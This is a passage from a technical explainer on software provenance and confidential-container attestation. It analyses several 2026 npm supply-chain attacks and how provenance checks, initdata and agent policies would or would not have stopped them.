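The certificate may not prevent this. Many projects generate L3 provenance by calling a shared workflow from another repository. As Santos-Grueiro explains, the certificate's main identity field then names the shared workflow's repository, and a separate field records the source repository. A verifier that checks only the main field would find the same identity for chatco/server and mallory/server.

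Santos-Grueiro's study of pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, examines how malicious releases can pass a check that only looks for the presence of evidence. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional setting that blocks a package release if its evidence is weaker than an earlier release's. The setting ranks a trusted publisher above provenance alone, and provenance above no evidence, but doesn't compare the repositories. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks in which intruders used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases, and applied pnpm's rule to them. The rule flagged 17 releases. With the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence, and for 13 of them, provenance from the attackers' own repository would have been enough. The reconstruction is partly inference, because registries have deleted the releases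 and it is unclear from some reports whether they carried provenance.

### Where the expected values come from

Provenance describes one artifact, while expectations are set for a package name and apply to all its versions. SLSA describes three ways to form expectations. In one, used by Go, the package name is the location of the source repository, so there is little to look up. In another, the producer declares the expected values. An attacker who can edit that declaration can make a malicious build pass the check, so the declaration must be protected too, for example by requiring two people to approve any change.

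The remaining method is trust on first use, in which the verifier accepts the first version it sees and raises an alert if later provenance differs. This needs no cooperation from the producer, but legitimate changes also trigger alerts. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that compares the full signing identity between releases. It raised at least one alert for 75.8% of packages with two or more Sigstore-signed releases, largely because the identity includes the Git branch or tag. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced the figure to 13.9%, but would hide a switch to an unofficial branch.

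pnpm's rule runs into the same difficulty. With the setting on, pnpm could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. One release caused 14 of these failures: semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version line. pnpm blocked it as a "possible package takeover". Of the 4,516 public GitHub repositories that Santos-Grueiro found using the setting, 37.1% exempt some releases from it.

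The chat company's users are in a better position than most because the audit report already cites a commit. If the auditor also names the repository, users don't have to rely on the company to identify either one.

### Letting one party check for others

Registries can verify provenance when a maintainer uploads a package, which protects even users who don't check it themselves. PyPI does this for its signed records and rejects any that fail. But this check doesn't protect users if an attacker compromises the registry. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) also notes that signing on npm and PyPI establishes who built a package but not which registry distributed it. This matters when an attacker publishes a public package under the same name as a company's private one.

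SLSA also defines a Verification Summary Attestation (VSA), a signed statement in which a verifier reports the result of its checks. Repositories use this format for the Source track's signed summaries. Suppose the auditor checks the provenance of a97c and issues a VSA. The VSA lists the image's digest, the auditor, the policy applied and the address from which users should fetch the image. It also gives the result, PASSED, and the level, Build L3.

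Users' software then has much less to do. It verifies the auditor's signature, the image's digest and the predicate type, much as it would for provenance. It also checks that the signing key belongs to the auditor named in the VSA, that the image came from the stated address, that the result is PASSED, and that the level is high enough. The address matters because the auditor may have approved an image for one purpose only. For example, the company might have a test version of its server that records conversations for debugging. If the VSA approves that version only for the test address, users should not accept it as the public server.

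A VSA can also record how many of the image's dependencies are at each SLSA level, including dependencies of dependencies, so the auditor could report on the many packages that a97c's own level doesn't cover. If the count is missing, the auditor makes no claim about them. SLSA gives confidentiality as another reason to use VSAs, since a company might not want to reveal a supplier, or that a release contains a security fix it hasn't announced. SignPath's *SLSA Attestations* describes a commercial signing service that offers VSAs without the technical build details. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* documents Macaron, an open-source tool that issues VSAs.

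A verification summary attestation (VSA) doesn't protect users against a dishonest or compromised verifier. It must identify the policy the verifier applied, but a user who can't read that policy doesn't know how strict it was. The standard format has no expiry date, and recording the time of the check is optional. If the verifier later learned that attackers had broken into the build platform, the old VSA would still pass verification, and the verifier would need some other way to warn users.

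### How much software has provenance

npm introduced provenance in 2023 and PyPI its signed publishing records in 2024. Estimates of how much software carries them vary widely with what the researchers counted.

| What was counted | Share with signed records |
|---|---|
| All uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Packages on crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems, by latest release, 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
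| Popular npm packages with regular releases, 2024–2026 | 51.4% |
| Random npm packages with regular releases, 2024–2026 | 25.9% |

The PyPI figure comes from PyPI (2025), the range across four registries from Solarin and colleagues, and the npm shares from Santos-Grueiro. The range is low partly because it covers every package, including those that no longer get new releases. The range also counts trusted-publishing records on crates.io, which are not signed provenance. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. Active projects are more likely to have an automated release workflow, and popular ones are even more likely to publish provenance.

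The number of PyPI projects using trusted publishing grew from 19,000 in November 2024 to more than 50,000 at the end of 2025. Over 20% of uploads in 2025 used it. But more than 80% of uploads that year had no signed record.

*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) reports interviews with 61 practitioners at nine companies that sell software and had made supply-chain security a priority. The most widely adopted measures were already in place before that effort began. Even at these companies, measures against attacks through components and build systems were in the early stages of adoption.

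### How often anyone checks it

There is much less research on checking. The most direct evidence concerns AI coding assistants, which now install a good deal of software for their users. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked assistants to install six research software projects and prepared nine versions of each. Some versions had valid signatures, provenance or other security information, others had a signature or provenance from the wrong issuer, and one had nothing added.

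In 1,920 trials with three models, the assistants opened any of this information before installing in only 9 (0.5%). They never ran a command to verify it, nor did they in a smaller set of trials with three of the most capable models. The most capable model cost $1.00 per trial and never looked at the information, while the one that looked most often cost $0.10. Because the assistants almost never looked at the information, forged provenance fared no worse than valid provenance. The study only tested installation from a local copy of the source code, not from a registry, and most of the 9 trials involved a single project.

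*Nothing Breaks* (2026) looked for signature checks in a collection of 711,923 file changes that AI agents made in real projects. Of these changes, 9,659 affected files that automate building or releasing software, and only 23 of those mentioned a tool for verifying signatures. Seven of the 23 added a check, and none removed one or made it optional. The count doesn't show how many projects verify signatures in files the agents didn't change, but it suggests that the agents seldom add such checks when they work on release automation.

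Difficulty may explain some of this neglect. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) examined the public repositories of five signing tools and found that verification and policy configuration were among the areas where users most often had trouble. Users state the expected repository and signer in a policy, so those who give up at that point lose the check that would catch the attacker's image e05b. Shan concludes that developers should build verification into the programs that run AI assistants, since neither the models nor a step requiring approval for each command led to any verification.

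## Malicious releases with valid provenance

Few users check provenance, but several attacks in 2026 would have got past many of those who did. In three of them, the malicious packages carried genuine, correctly signed build records. Researchers also found a flaw that would have let strangers publish new versions with valid provenance for more than 1,500 packages. All four cases involved npm, but each had a different weak point.

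### TanStack: a poisoned build

TanStack maintains popular JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in about six minutes, according to the security firm Rapid7. The malware stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI, which develops language models. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that attackers used credentials from this attack to publish a malicious code-editor extension, which they then used to breach GitHub.

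The attack exploited weak isolation between builds. One of TanStack's workflows ran code proposed by outsiders and shared a build cache with the release workflow (SLSA, 2026). The attackers' code reached the release job by poisoning the cache, then took the job's identity token and used it to publish the packages.

The provenance listed GitHub's hosted machines, the repository TanStack/router, and the release workflow on the main branch. All of this was accurate, and the attackers hadn't modified the release workflow. But the malicious code came from the cache, not the listed source, so a reviewer of the repository would have missed it, as in the SolarWinds attack.

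Several reports described the packages as having Build L3 provenance. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, and that a platform meeting L3 would have blocked the attack. The second claim is true almost by definition, because a platform that lets one build poison another's cache doesn't meet L3. But a project on GitHub could easily have adopted only part of what L3 requires. If TanStack had moved signing into a separate workflow, the malicious code could not have reached the signing identity. It could still have altered the packages before that workflow signed their provenance, so TanStack also needed an isolated cache.

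The one clue outside the provenance was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed. A test step caught a problem, but only after the stolen token had been used to publish the packages. Standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. SLSA suggests that projects set an alert for packages published during failed runs.

### Red Hat: an unprotected branch

On 1 June, attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's packages. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks such attacks, reports that the campaign grew to over 80 packages within days.

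BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes how the attackers used a maintainer's account, probably with credentials stolen from the maintainer's computer. Red Hat's main branch accepted only reviewed changes, and the attackers did not bypass this protection. Instead, they put their own release workflow on temporary branches, most of which lasted about a minute or less.

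npm accepted the resulting packages because of how it identifies a trusted workflow. It checks the organisation, the repository and the workflow's filename, but not the branch. A maintainer can restrict the branch through an optional GitHub feature called an environment. BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat had not required one, since publishing from arbitrary branches worked. PyPI uses the same model, so the Python packages that a model server depends on can have the same weakness.

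For one malicious release, the provenance correctly listed a branch named oidc-61fff775, which had existed for about a second. A higher Build level would not have helped, since an L3 platform would have recorded the same branch. Users could have rejected the release by comparing the branch with the one they expected, a check that is already part of SLSA's verification procedure. Requiring Source L4 would also have excluded the release, because no second person had approved the code on that branch.

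### GHAPPIER: a stolen account

GHAPPIER is a loader, a program that fetches and runs other malware. The security firm CloudSEK found it in dforge-mcp, an npm package that lets AI assistants use an outside tool. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that somebody used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September. The first malicious release broke installation. The second worked and remained the latest version for almost 36 minutes.

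This attacker could push straight to the main branch, and changed the release workflow to start after any push and publish unattended. The provenance named the right repository and the attacker's own commit. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm, and describes each step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key". It could not determine how the attacker got access, but suspects malware on a developer's machine.

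No Build level would have made a difference here, because the platform built what the repository contained and recorded the build accurately. Source L4 would have required a second person to approve the commit, so one stolen account would not have been enough. But a project with a single maintainer can't reach that level.

npm's optional staging step, with its second authentication factor, would have been more practical. Because the step is part of the registry, an attacker can't remove it by editing the project's workflow.

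The loader ran only when someone started the tool, not when they installed the package. CloudSEK linked GHAPPIER to at least 65 public repositories and 22 accounts, but found no evidence that it had compromised an organisation.

### Abandoned repository names

Exploiting the flaw that Bloom Security discovered did not require a stolen account. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository by name, such as chatco/server, although GitHub's identity tokens also contain a permanent number for each repository. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could claim the old name and publish the package from there.

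*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the exposed packages together had more than a million downloads a month. Bloom's count already excluded the popular names that GitHub permanently retires. The researchers carried out the whole attack on their own package. Nobody knows whether an attacker did the same to anyone else's package.

According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), the attack worked only if the registered repository had never published a version of the package, because npm ignored the permanent number only until the first successful publication.

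A hijacked release would have had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. In the earlier chat company example, a user could spot mallory/server because the name was wrong. Here the attacker's repository would have the name the maintainer had registered, so a user checking for that name wouldn't notice the change. To detect it, the user would have to compare the repositories' permanent numbers or accept only a commit that an auditor had already read. SLSA's levels don't cover this flaw, which lay in how the registry decided who could upload.

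Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced that a new trusted-publishing configuration would expire unless the project used it to publish within 48 hours. The first successful publication ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say in its statement whether this also applies to configurations that published before the change.

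### New defaults and new options

GitHub made several other changes during 2026. Some protect every project automatically, while others help only maintainers who turn them on.

| Change | Default or optional | Most relevant case |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows that outsiders can trigger may read the shared build cache but not write to it | Default | TanStack |
| GitHub's standard tool for fetching code refuses outsiders' code in commonly exploited workflows | Default | TanStack |
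| Staged publishing on npm | Optional | Red Hat, GHAPPIER |
| npm no longer runs packages' installation scripts automatically | Default | Red Hat |
| Dependabot waits three days before proposing a new version | Default | All three attacks |

InfoQ (2026) reports that the change to the fetching tool also applies to projects that had pinned their workflows to an older version. Even so, attacks through trusted publishing continued. In July, attackers used it to distribute malicious packages from AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing software interfaces. Microsoft (2026) found that a vulnerable workflow had first run the attackers' code, and that a proposed fix had been awaiting review since May.

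Blocking installation scripts would have stopped the Red Hat malware from running during installation. It would not have stopped GHAPPIER, which ran when the user started the tool. Paul McCarty, a researcher quoted in *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), expects many developers to approve blocked scripts without looking at them, because they mainly want the build to finish.

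Dependabot's delay would have prevented it from proposing the malicious GHAPPIER release, because a newer version replaced that release within the hour. The delay works only if someone else notices the problem within three days.

None of the improvements in GitHub's July list makes npm check the branch, so maintainers still have to set up an environment to close the gap that the Red Hat attackers used. Maintainers who choose staged publishing can now approve a package only after malware scanning has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

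### The dispute over false confidence

Critics argue that provenance makes users trust packages that they shouldn't. BoostSecurity compares it to the browser padlock, which showed that a connection was encrypted but which many people took to mean that the site was safe. BoostSecurity also quotes the researcher Adnan Khan, who says trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs, or personal access tokens, are credentials for a GitHub account. A thief who once needed npm credentials can now steal GitHub credentials instead, and the malicious release will come with valid provenance.

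Defenders reply that provenance, as SLSA describes it, records what happened in a build and was never a statement about anyone's intentions. SLSA says users need their own policy to decide whether what happened is good enough.

This reply works well for GHAPPIER and Red Hat, where the provenance identified the malicious commit. It works less well for TanStack, because provenance is supposed to show users whether the published files came from the listed source. The malicious code came from elsewhere, and nothing in the provenance showed this. SLSA can fairly blame the L2 platform, but it was easy for reporters to mistake the records for L3 because the format doesn't state a level.

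How much confidence was justified depends on what a user checked. This table applies five checks to the three attacks, assuming for the last one that the builds were reproducible:

| Check | TanStack | Red Hat | GHAPPIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provenance has a valid signature | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The repository and workflow filename are as expected | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The branch is the usual release branch | Passes | Fails | Passes |
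| An auditor has read the listed commit | Passes, if the auditor read it | Fails | Fails |
| An independent rebuild of the listed commit matches | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The critics are therefore right about the most common check, which looks only for valid provenance from the right repository and would have accepted all three malicious releases. A user who required both an audited commit and a matching rebuild would have rejected all of them. The chat company's users have an audit of commit 4be1, so they could apply both checks to image a97c if its build is reproducible. But nobody audits every release of the hundreds of packages inside the image, and one of those releases could be malicious despite having valid provenance, as happened with TanStack.

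Provenance also helped investigators after the attacks. npm deleted the malicious Red Hat versions, but Sigstore's public log kept their repository, branch and commit, so BoostSecurity could match a deleted release to the branch that produced it. CloudSEK also found the GHAPPIER attacker's commit in the log. The TanStack provenance was less useful because, although it could lead an investigator to the workflow that published the packages, the commit it listed was not the source of the malware. Provenance could not identify who had installed the packages in any of these cases.

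Attacks in which provenance was missing are the best argument for it. Somebody used a stolen token to manually publish malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* reports that these versions had no provenance, whereas legitimate axios releases come from a verified pipeline. A user who required provenance would have rejected the malicious versions. The blog Adventures in Nodeland, by contrast, cites the attack as a failure of provenance and says the malicious package's provenance was valid.

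A similar mismatch appeared in November, when malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a Python package for building AI agents, reached PyPI. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that the project's repository had no release matching the first malicious version and no malicious code on its main branch. This suggests someone built that version elsewhere and uploaded it directly, although investigators have not confirmed the cause.

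A release's missing provenance protects only users who check for provenance. OpenAI's process for signing its Mac applications downloaded the malicious axios version automatically, and the company had to replace the certificates for ChatGPT's desktop app and two other products. According to Adventures in Nodeland, OpenAI traced the problem to a workflow that didn't pin an exact commit and had no minimum age for new packages.

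## How a confidential container is measured

To learn whether the chat company's server is running image a97c, a user needs evidence from the server's processor. But the processor measures a virtual machine as it starts, and the container arrives later, at the request of a host that the user doesn't trust.

### A virtual machine for each pod

Companies that run many containers often use Kubernetes, which distributes them over a group of machines called a cluster. The company describes a pod in a file, the pod specification. Kubernetes' central services, its control plane, pick a machine and have it start the pod. Cluster administrators can normally run commands inside any pod.

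Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each pod in its own virtual machine. The Confidential Containers project makes that machine a CVM and adds software for hardware attestation. The CVM holds the pod and a few helper programs. Confidential Containers' *Design Overview* treats everything else as untrusted, including the hypervisor, other pods and the Kubernetes control plane. Red Hat (2026), which sells a version of Kubernetes, adds the cluster's operators to that list.

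The project runs each pod in its own CVM, which keeps traffic between closely related containers inside the CVM and the amount of trusted software fairly small. It also considered putting a whole Kubernetes machine in one CVM, but that would have meant trusting much more software, including the program that carries out the control plane's instructions. It considered giving every container its own TEE too, but traffic between closely related containers would then have passed through the untrusted host.

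The Kata shim runs on the host, starts the CVM, and passes requests such as "create a container" to the Kata agent, which carries them out inside the CVM. Since the host is untrusted, any of these requests could be hostile.

### The start sequence

For the chat company's server, the start goes roughly as follows:

1. The control plane assigns the pod to a machine, and the shim asks the hypervisor for a CVM.
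2. The hypervisor loads the first software into the CVM's memory, and the processor measures it. This always includes the firmware, and on many systems also the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the kernel command line, a string of options for the kernel.
3. The host supplies a digest of the pod's configuration, which the processor copies into the evidence.
4. The firmware starts the kernel, and the kernel opens the root filesystem, which contains the Kata agent and the other helper programs.
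5. A helper program compares the pod's configuration with the digest from step 3.
6. The agent starts and receives a request to create a container. It checks the request against a policy in the configuration.
7. The CVM downloads image a97c and starts the server.

The root filesystem in step 4 also needs protection, because a host that could edit it could replace the agent. *Building Trust into OS images for Confidential Containers* (Kulke, 2024) describes two solutions. One is to pack all the helper programs into the initial ramdisk, an archive that the kernel unpacks into memory as it starts. The launch measurement can then cover them directly, but the archive can take up about twice its own size in memory.

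The other solution leaves the filesystem on disk and protects it with dm-verity, a Linux feature. A build tool hashes each block of the disk, then hashes groups of those digests, and so on up to a single root hash. The kernel checks every block it reads against this tree of hashes. In Kulke's demonstration, changing one letter in a file on the disk made later reads of the file fail.

The root hash can go on the kernel command line. The processor then indirectly covers every byte of the filesystem by measuring the command line. If it didn't measure the command line, a host could supply an altered disk with a matching root hash, and the kernel would accept both.

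### The extension formula

A measurement register has a fixed size, but a machine loads many pieces of software as it starts. The register therefore combines them in a chain. Each new digest *extends* the register:

new = H(old || digest)

H is a hash function, and || means joining two strings end to end. Suppose the register starts at 0000, the kernel in the chat company's CVM has the digest 71f3, and its command line has the digest b8c2. (These values are invented too.)

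| Step | Old value | Digest added | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Kernel | 0000 | 71f3 | H(0000 \|\| 71f3) = 5e90 |
| 2. Command line | 5e90 | b8c2 | H(5e90 \|\| b8c2) = c416 |

Anyone who knows which kernel and command line to expect can repeat the calculation and get c416. Adding the same two digests in the opposite order gives H(0000 || b8c2) = 2da7 and then H(2da7 || 71f3) = 90fb. Changing one byte of the kernel changes its digest, 71f3, and therefore changes 5e90 and c416.

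Software can extend a register but can't set it to a value of its choice. In a measured boot, each stage measures the next one before handing over control, so a malicious kernel's digest has already been added to the register by the time the kernel runs. The kernel can add more digests, but finding one that makes the register hash to c416 again is infeasible.

The final value doesn't show which component changed, so systems also keep a log of the individual digests. A verifier replays the log through the formula and checks that the result matches the value in the evidence, which means it doesn't have to trust the log.

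### What SEV-SNP and TDX report

On AMD's SEV-SNP, a separate security processor on the chip keeps a single launch measurement. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the processor extends this measurement with each page (a fixed-size block of memory) that the hypervisor adds at launch, together with data about the page. The measurement is final once the launch ends.

Intel's TDX has a similar launch measurement, called MRTD. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how TDX extends MRTD with the address of each page, then with the page's contents in 256-byte chunks, each with its address. The same code loaded at a different address therefore gives a different measurement. After the pages are measured, the hypervisor closes MRTD to further changes.

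TDX also has four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which start at zero and which software inside the CVM can extend at any time. A program can't overwrite them, because any write to one of these registers extends it (Linux kernel documentation, 2025).

| Content of the evidence | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at launch | MEASUREMENT | MRTD |
| Later boot stages and events | No register | RTMR0 to RTMR3 |
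| Digest that the host supplies at launch | HOST_DATA, 32 bytes | MRCONFIGID, 48 bytes |
| Report data, chosen by software in the CVM | REPORT_DATA | REPORTDATA |

The launch measurement covers different software on different platforms. On Google's SEV-SNP machines, it covers the firmware and the starting state of each virtual processor, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*. Renting a machine with more processors therefore changes the measurement even if the software is identical. The measurement doesn't include the kernel. Google measures that with a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that many computers use to record which software they start, so the user has to trust the virtual TPM as well as AMD's hardware.

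SEV-SNP can cover the kernel through measured direct boot. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) explains that the firmware contains digests of the kernel, initial ramdisk and command line, and checks each of them during boot. Measuring the firmware therefore covers all three.

Cloud providers also use TDX's runtime registers differently. *Intel TDX Demystified* describes RTMR1 as holding the kernel, initial ramdisk and boot options. Google records the boot loader in RTMR1, and the kernel and its command line in RTMR2. Phala, whose dstack software runs applications in CVMs, records the kernel in RTMR1, and the initial ramdisk and boot options in RTMR2. A verifier therefore can't reuse one provider's reference values for another, even if both run the same kernel.

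### A generic machine for any container

Confidential Containers uses the same guest image for every workload, so one set of reference values can serve many customers. But this also means the launch measurement is the same whether the CVM later runs a97c or e05b, the modified server that saves conversations.

*Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025) evaluates three ways to close this gap. The first is to restrict the control plane to a few predictable operations, which would take a lot of work because its interface is huge and still growing.

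Another approach is to record every request to the agent in a runtime register, so that a verifier could replay the pod's whole history. SEV-SNP has no such register. The history is also hard to predict. In an example from Kulke's *Policing a Sandbox*, launching one simple web server produced at least a dozen requests, some of them for a second, "pause" container that Kubernetes adds to every pod. Kubernetes also inserts environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start), and a cluster's plug-ins can rewrite a pod specification before the pod starts.

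The project chose the third option, a policy that the CVM itself enforces. The policy specifies what must not vary, such as the image digest, and allows harmless differences. The evidence then identifies the policy in force instead of listing what happened. A user who knows that the policy allows only a97c can conclude that any container in the pod came from a97c.

### Binding the policy to the evidence with initdata

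The policy differs for each workload, so it can't be part of the generic guest image. The host passes it to the CVM in a text document called initdata. According to CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the project, initdata also contains a policy on container images and the details of the server that will check the evidence. The chat company writes this document and attaches it to the pod specification.

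The host could edit initdata before it reaches the CVM, so two checks protect it. At launch, the host must supply a digest of initdata, which goes into the HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID field and can't change afterwards. Inside the CVM, a helper program hashes the initdata it received and compares the result with this field. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* explains that the company's Kata-based product, Contrast, does this before the agent starts and aborts if the two values differ. Later, a verifier outside the CVM compares the field in the evidence with the digest it expects.

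Suppose the company's initdata has the digest 3f6d, and the host would prefer a looser version with the digest 88a0:

| Document passed to the CVM | Digest supplied at launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3f6d | 3f6d | The CVM starts, and the verifier accepts it |
| 88a0 | 3f6d | The CVM stops |
| 88a0 | 88a0 | The CVM starts, but the verifier rejects it |

In the last case, the host runs a genuine CVM with its own rules. Users are safe only if somebody compares the field with 3f6d and refuses to send secrets or prompts when it differs. A verifier that checks only the launch measurement would accept this machine. The host could also alter the helper program to remove the check inside the CVM, but that program is part of the measured root filesystem, so the launch measurement would no longer match the expected value.

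The processor holds the initdata digest in a field that a malicious container can't change, even if it escapes into the CVM's operating system. It might seem simpler for the helper program to hash initdata, store the digest, and add it to the evidence later, but Kulke rejects this because people regularly find ways to escape containers, and an escaped container could rewrite the stored digest. On systems that rely on a virtual TPM, the CVM instead extends one of the TPM's registers with the initdata digest.

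The digest covers the document exactly as written, so the *Initdata Specification* points out that the same settings have different digests in JSON and TOML. A 48-byte SHA-384 digest fits in TDX's MRCONFIGID field, but SEV-SNP has room for only the first 32 bytes. A 32-byte digest on TDX gets zeros at the end. The verifier has to shorten or pad its expected value in the same way.

Initdata isn't secret, because the host has to handle it in readable form. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* warns that anyone with permission to view the pod can retrieve the policy, which may contain passwords if the pod receives them through environment variables.

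### A policy for the chat server

The agent checks each request against the policy before acting on it, and rejects whatever the policy doesn't allow, according to Kata Containers. Authors write policies in a language named Rego. A shortened policy for the chat company might look like this:

```rego
package agent_policy

default CreateSandboxRequest := true
default StartContainerRequest := true
default CreateContainerRequest := false
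default ExecProcessRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
  count(input.storages) == 1
  input.storages[0].source == "chatco/server@sha256:a97c"
  input.OCI.Process.Args == ["serve", "--weights", "/models/d302"]
}
```

The first two rules let the host set up the pod and start containers that already exist. The next two stop it from creating containers or running extra commands inside them. The last block makes an exception for a container whose only image is a97c and whose start command is exactly the one shown. A working policy would also have to admit the pause container, allow routine requests such as those for statistics, and limit the environment variables.

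The start command matters because an image can contain many programs. If the policy fixed only the digest, the host could start a97c with an option that logs every prompt, or start a command shell from the image instead of the server. The sample policy in Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* checks the image digest but not the start command, and it requires only one of the storage entries in a request to match. The same page recommends a tool, genpolicy, that derives a fuller policy from the pod specification.

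With no policy, or a loose one, the host has several ways to reach users' conversations without breaking the hardware:

| Gap in the policy | What the host could do |
|---|---|
| Any image allowed | Start e05b in a genuine CVM |
| Image named by tag instead of digest | Supply e05b under the expected name |
| Start command not checked | Run a97c with logging turned on |
| Environment variables not checked | Change a setting that the server reads when it starts |
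| Extra commands allowed | Open a shell in the running container and read prompts |

The last row describes an ordinary Kubernetes feature that administrators use for debugging. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns customers not to use its permissive default policy in production, and says they must at least block these commands. A policy can also permit particular commands. In one of Kulke's tests, the agent ran `whoami`, which the policy listed, and rejected `ls`, which it didn't.

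### Getting the image into the CVM

Ordinary Kata Containers download an image on the host and share its files with the virtual machine. A hostile host could read the files, or change them after a check. In Confidential Containers, a component on the host intercepts the download and hands it to a program inside the CVM, which fetches and unpacks the image. In the Contrast system, this program proceeds only if the image's digest matches the one in the policy, so neither the registry nor the network has to be trustworthy.

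The chain now runs from the evidence to the image. The evidence contains 3f6d, which identifies the initdata. The initdata contains the policy, and the policy contains a97c, which identifies the image. The launch measurement identifies the software that enforces these links. If any part of this chain is missing, genuine evidence from a genuine processor doesn't show which server is running.

Confidential Containers also supports signed images. Instead of fixing one digest, the company could require a signature from its own key, which would let it release new versions without changing the initdata. But the same evidence would then match every image the company had ever signed, including e05b if it chose to sign that, so a user who wants the audited version needs the digest.

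The policy also has to be written correctly. Edgeless Systems warns that a company must generate it in an environment it trusts, since malware there could weaken the policy before anyone measures it. The policy also has to change with the agent, because a rule that was strict for one version may not be strict for the next. Kulke notes that changes to Kata's interface could inadvertently introduce new ways to attack a CVM, because Kata also serves users who don't need confidentiality.

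The agent checks each request separately, so even a carefully generated policy can't easily require one container to finish before another starts. Edgeless Systems says a host can start Contrast's containers in any order or leave some out, and can omit environment variables that the policy expects. If the chat company ran a filter in a separate container to remove personal details from prompts, the host might start the model server without the filter. The company could prevent this by making the server wait for a response from the filter before doing any work.

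### What load-time measurement leaves out

The digest a97c covers the files in the image. Model weights are often too large to include, so a server typically reads them from a separate disk or downloads them. The policy above fixes the path `/models/d302`, but the host may control what is stored there. Contrast doesn't check the integrity of any volume except the container's own root filesystem. Unless the server hashes the weights and compares the result with d302, the evidence doesn't show which weights it loaded.

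**Changes after the start.** After a month of running, a CVM still produces evidence with the same launch measurement as on the first day. If an attacker took control of the server through a malicious prompt during that month, the measurement would not show it. Kulke lists language models among the long-running workloads that would benefit from continuous measurement.

Galanou and colleagues built a prototype for SEV-SNP that does some of this. Small programs in the CVM's kernel record events that a verifier has asked for, such as changes to security settings, and link the records to the hardware evidence. The researchers report low overhead. They focus mainly on CVMs that several customers share, where one customer may not know what another has installed. A pod with its own CVM and a strict policy avoids much of that problem. Because the recording programs run in the CVM's kernel, an attacker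 who controlled the kernel could interfere with new records.

TDX's runtime registers help in a more limited way. Software can record an event in RTMR3 and can't erase it later, but RTMR3 only reflects events that software has been written to record. A break-in won't appear there unless some software detects and records it.

On SEV-SNP, the host gives the CVM a memory page listing the processor's features. The launch measurement doesn't include the contents of this page, according to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. AMD's security processor checks them instead, but this helps only if the kernel uses the checked values throughout the boot.

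The evidence describes only one CVM. If the server sends conversations to a database on another machine, the user needs separate evidence about that database, or an audit of a97c that shows what the server sends to it.

A measurement identifies code whether or not the code has bugs. The Confidential Containers project says that running an application this way doesn't guarantee that it is confidential or secure, and tells developers to focus on the interfaces that cross the CVM's boundary. The agent policy can close most of the host's interfaces to the chat server, but not the one that accepts prompts from the public.

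## How hardware evidence is checked and secrets are released

The chat company's CVM can produce evidence that contains the boot measurement c416 and the initdata digest 3f6d. Someone still has to compare these values with the expected ones and withhold secrets from the CVM if they differ.

### The roles in hardware attestation

In the RATS architecture, the attester is the machine that produces evidence, and the relying party is whoever acts on the verifier's result, for example by sending a key. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the keys that sign evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements the verifier should expect.

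The Confidential Containers project implements these roles with two helper programs inside the CVM and a group of services outside it, named Trustee. Red Hat maps them as follows:

| Role | Component | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Attestation Agent, in the CVM | Gets evidence from the hardware and sends it to Trustee |
| Attester | Confidential Data Hub, in the CVM | Fetches secrets for the containers |
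| Verifier | Attestation Service, in Trustee | Checks the evidence |
| Relying party | Key Broker Service, in Trustee | Stores secrets and decides whether to release them |
| Reference value provider | Reference Value Provider Service, in Trustee | Stores the expected measurements |

Trustee typically works on behalf of the guest's owner, according to Confidential Containers. In this example, the owner is the chat company, not its users.

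### One exchange with the key broker

Suppose the company encrypts the weights file d302 and loads the decryption key into Trustee. The encrypted file can then sit on a disk that the host controls. When the server starts, it asks the Confidential Data Hub for the key through a local address inside the CVM, as in the setup that Confidential DevHub's *The Trustee operator* describes. The CVM and Trustee then follow the *KBS Attestation Protocol*:

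1. **Request.** The CVM sends its protocol version and its type of TEE, such as SEV-SNP.
2. **Challenge.** The Key Broker Service replies with a nonce, which is a value it uses only once, and a cookie that identifies the session.
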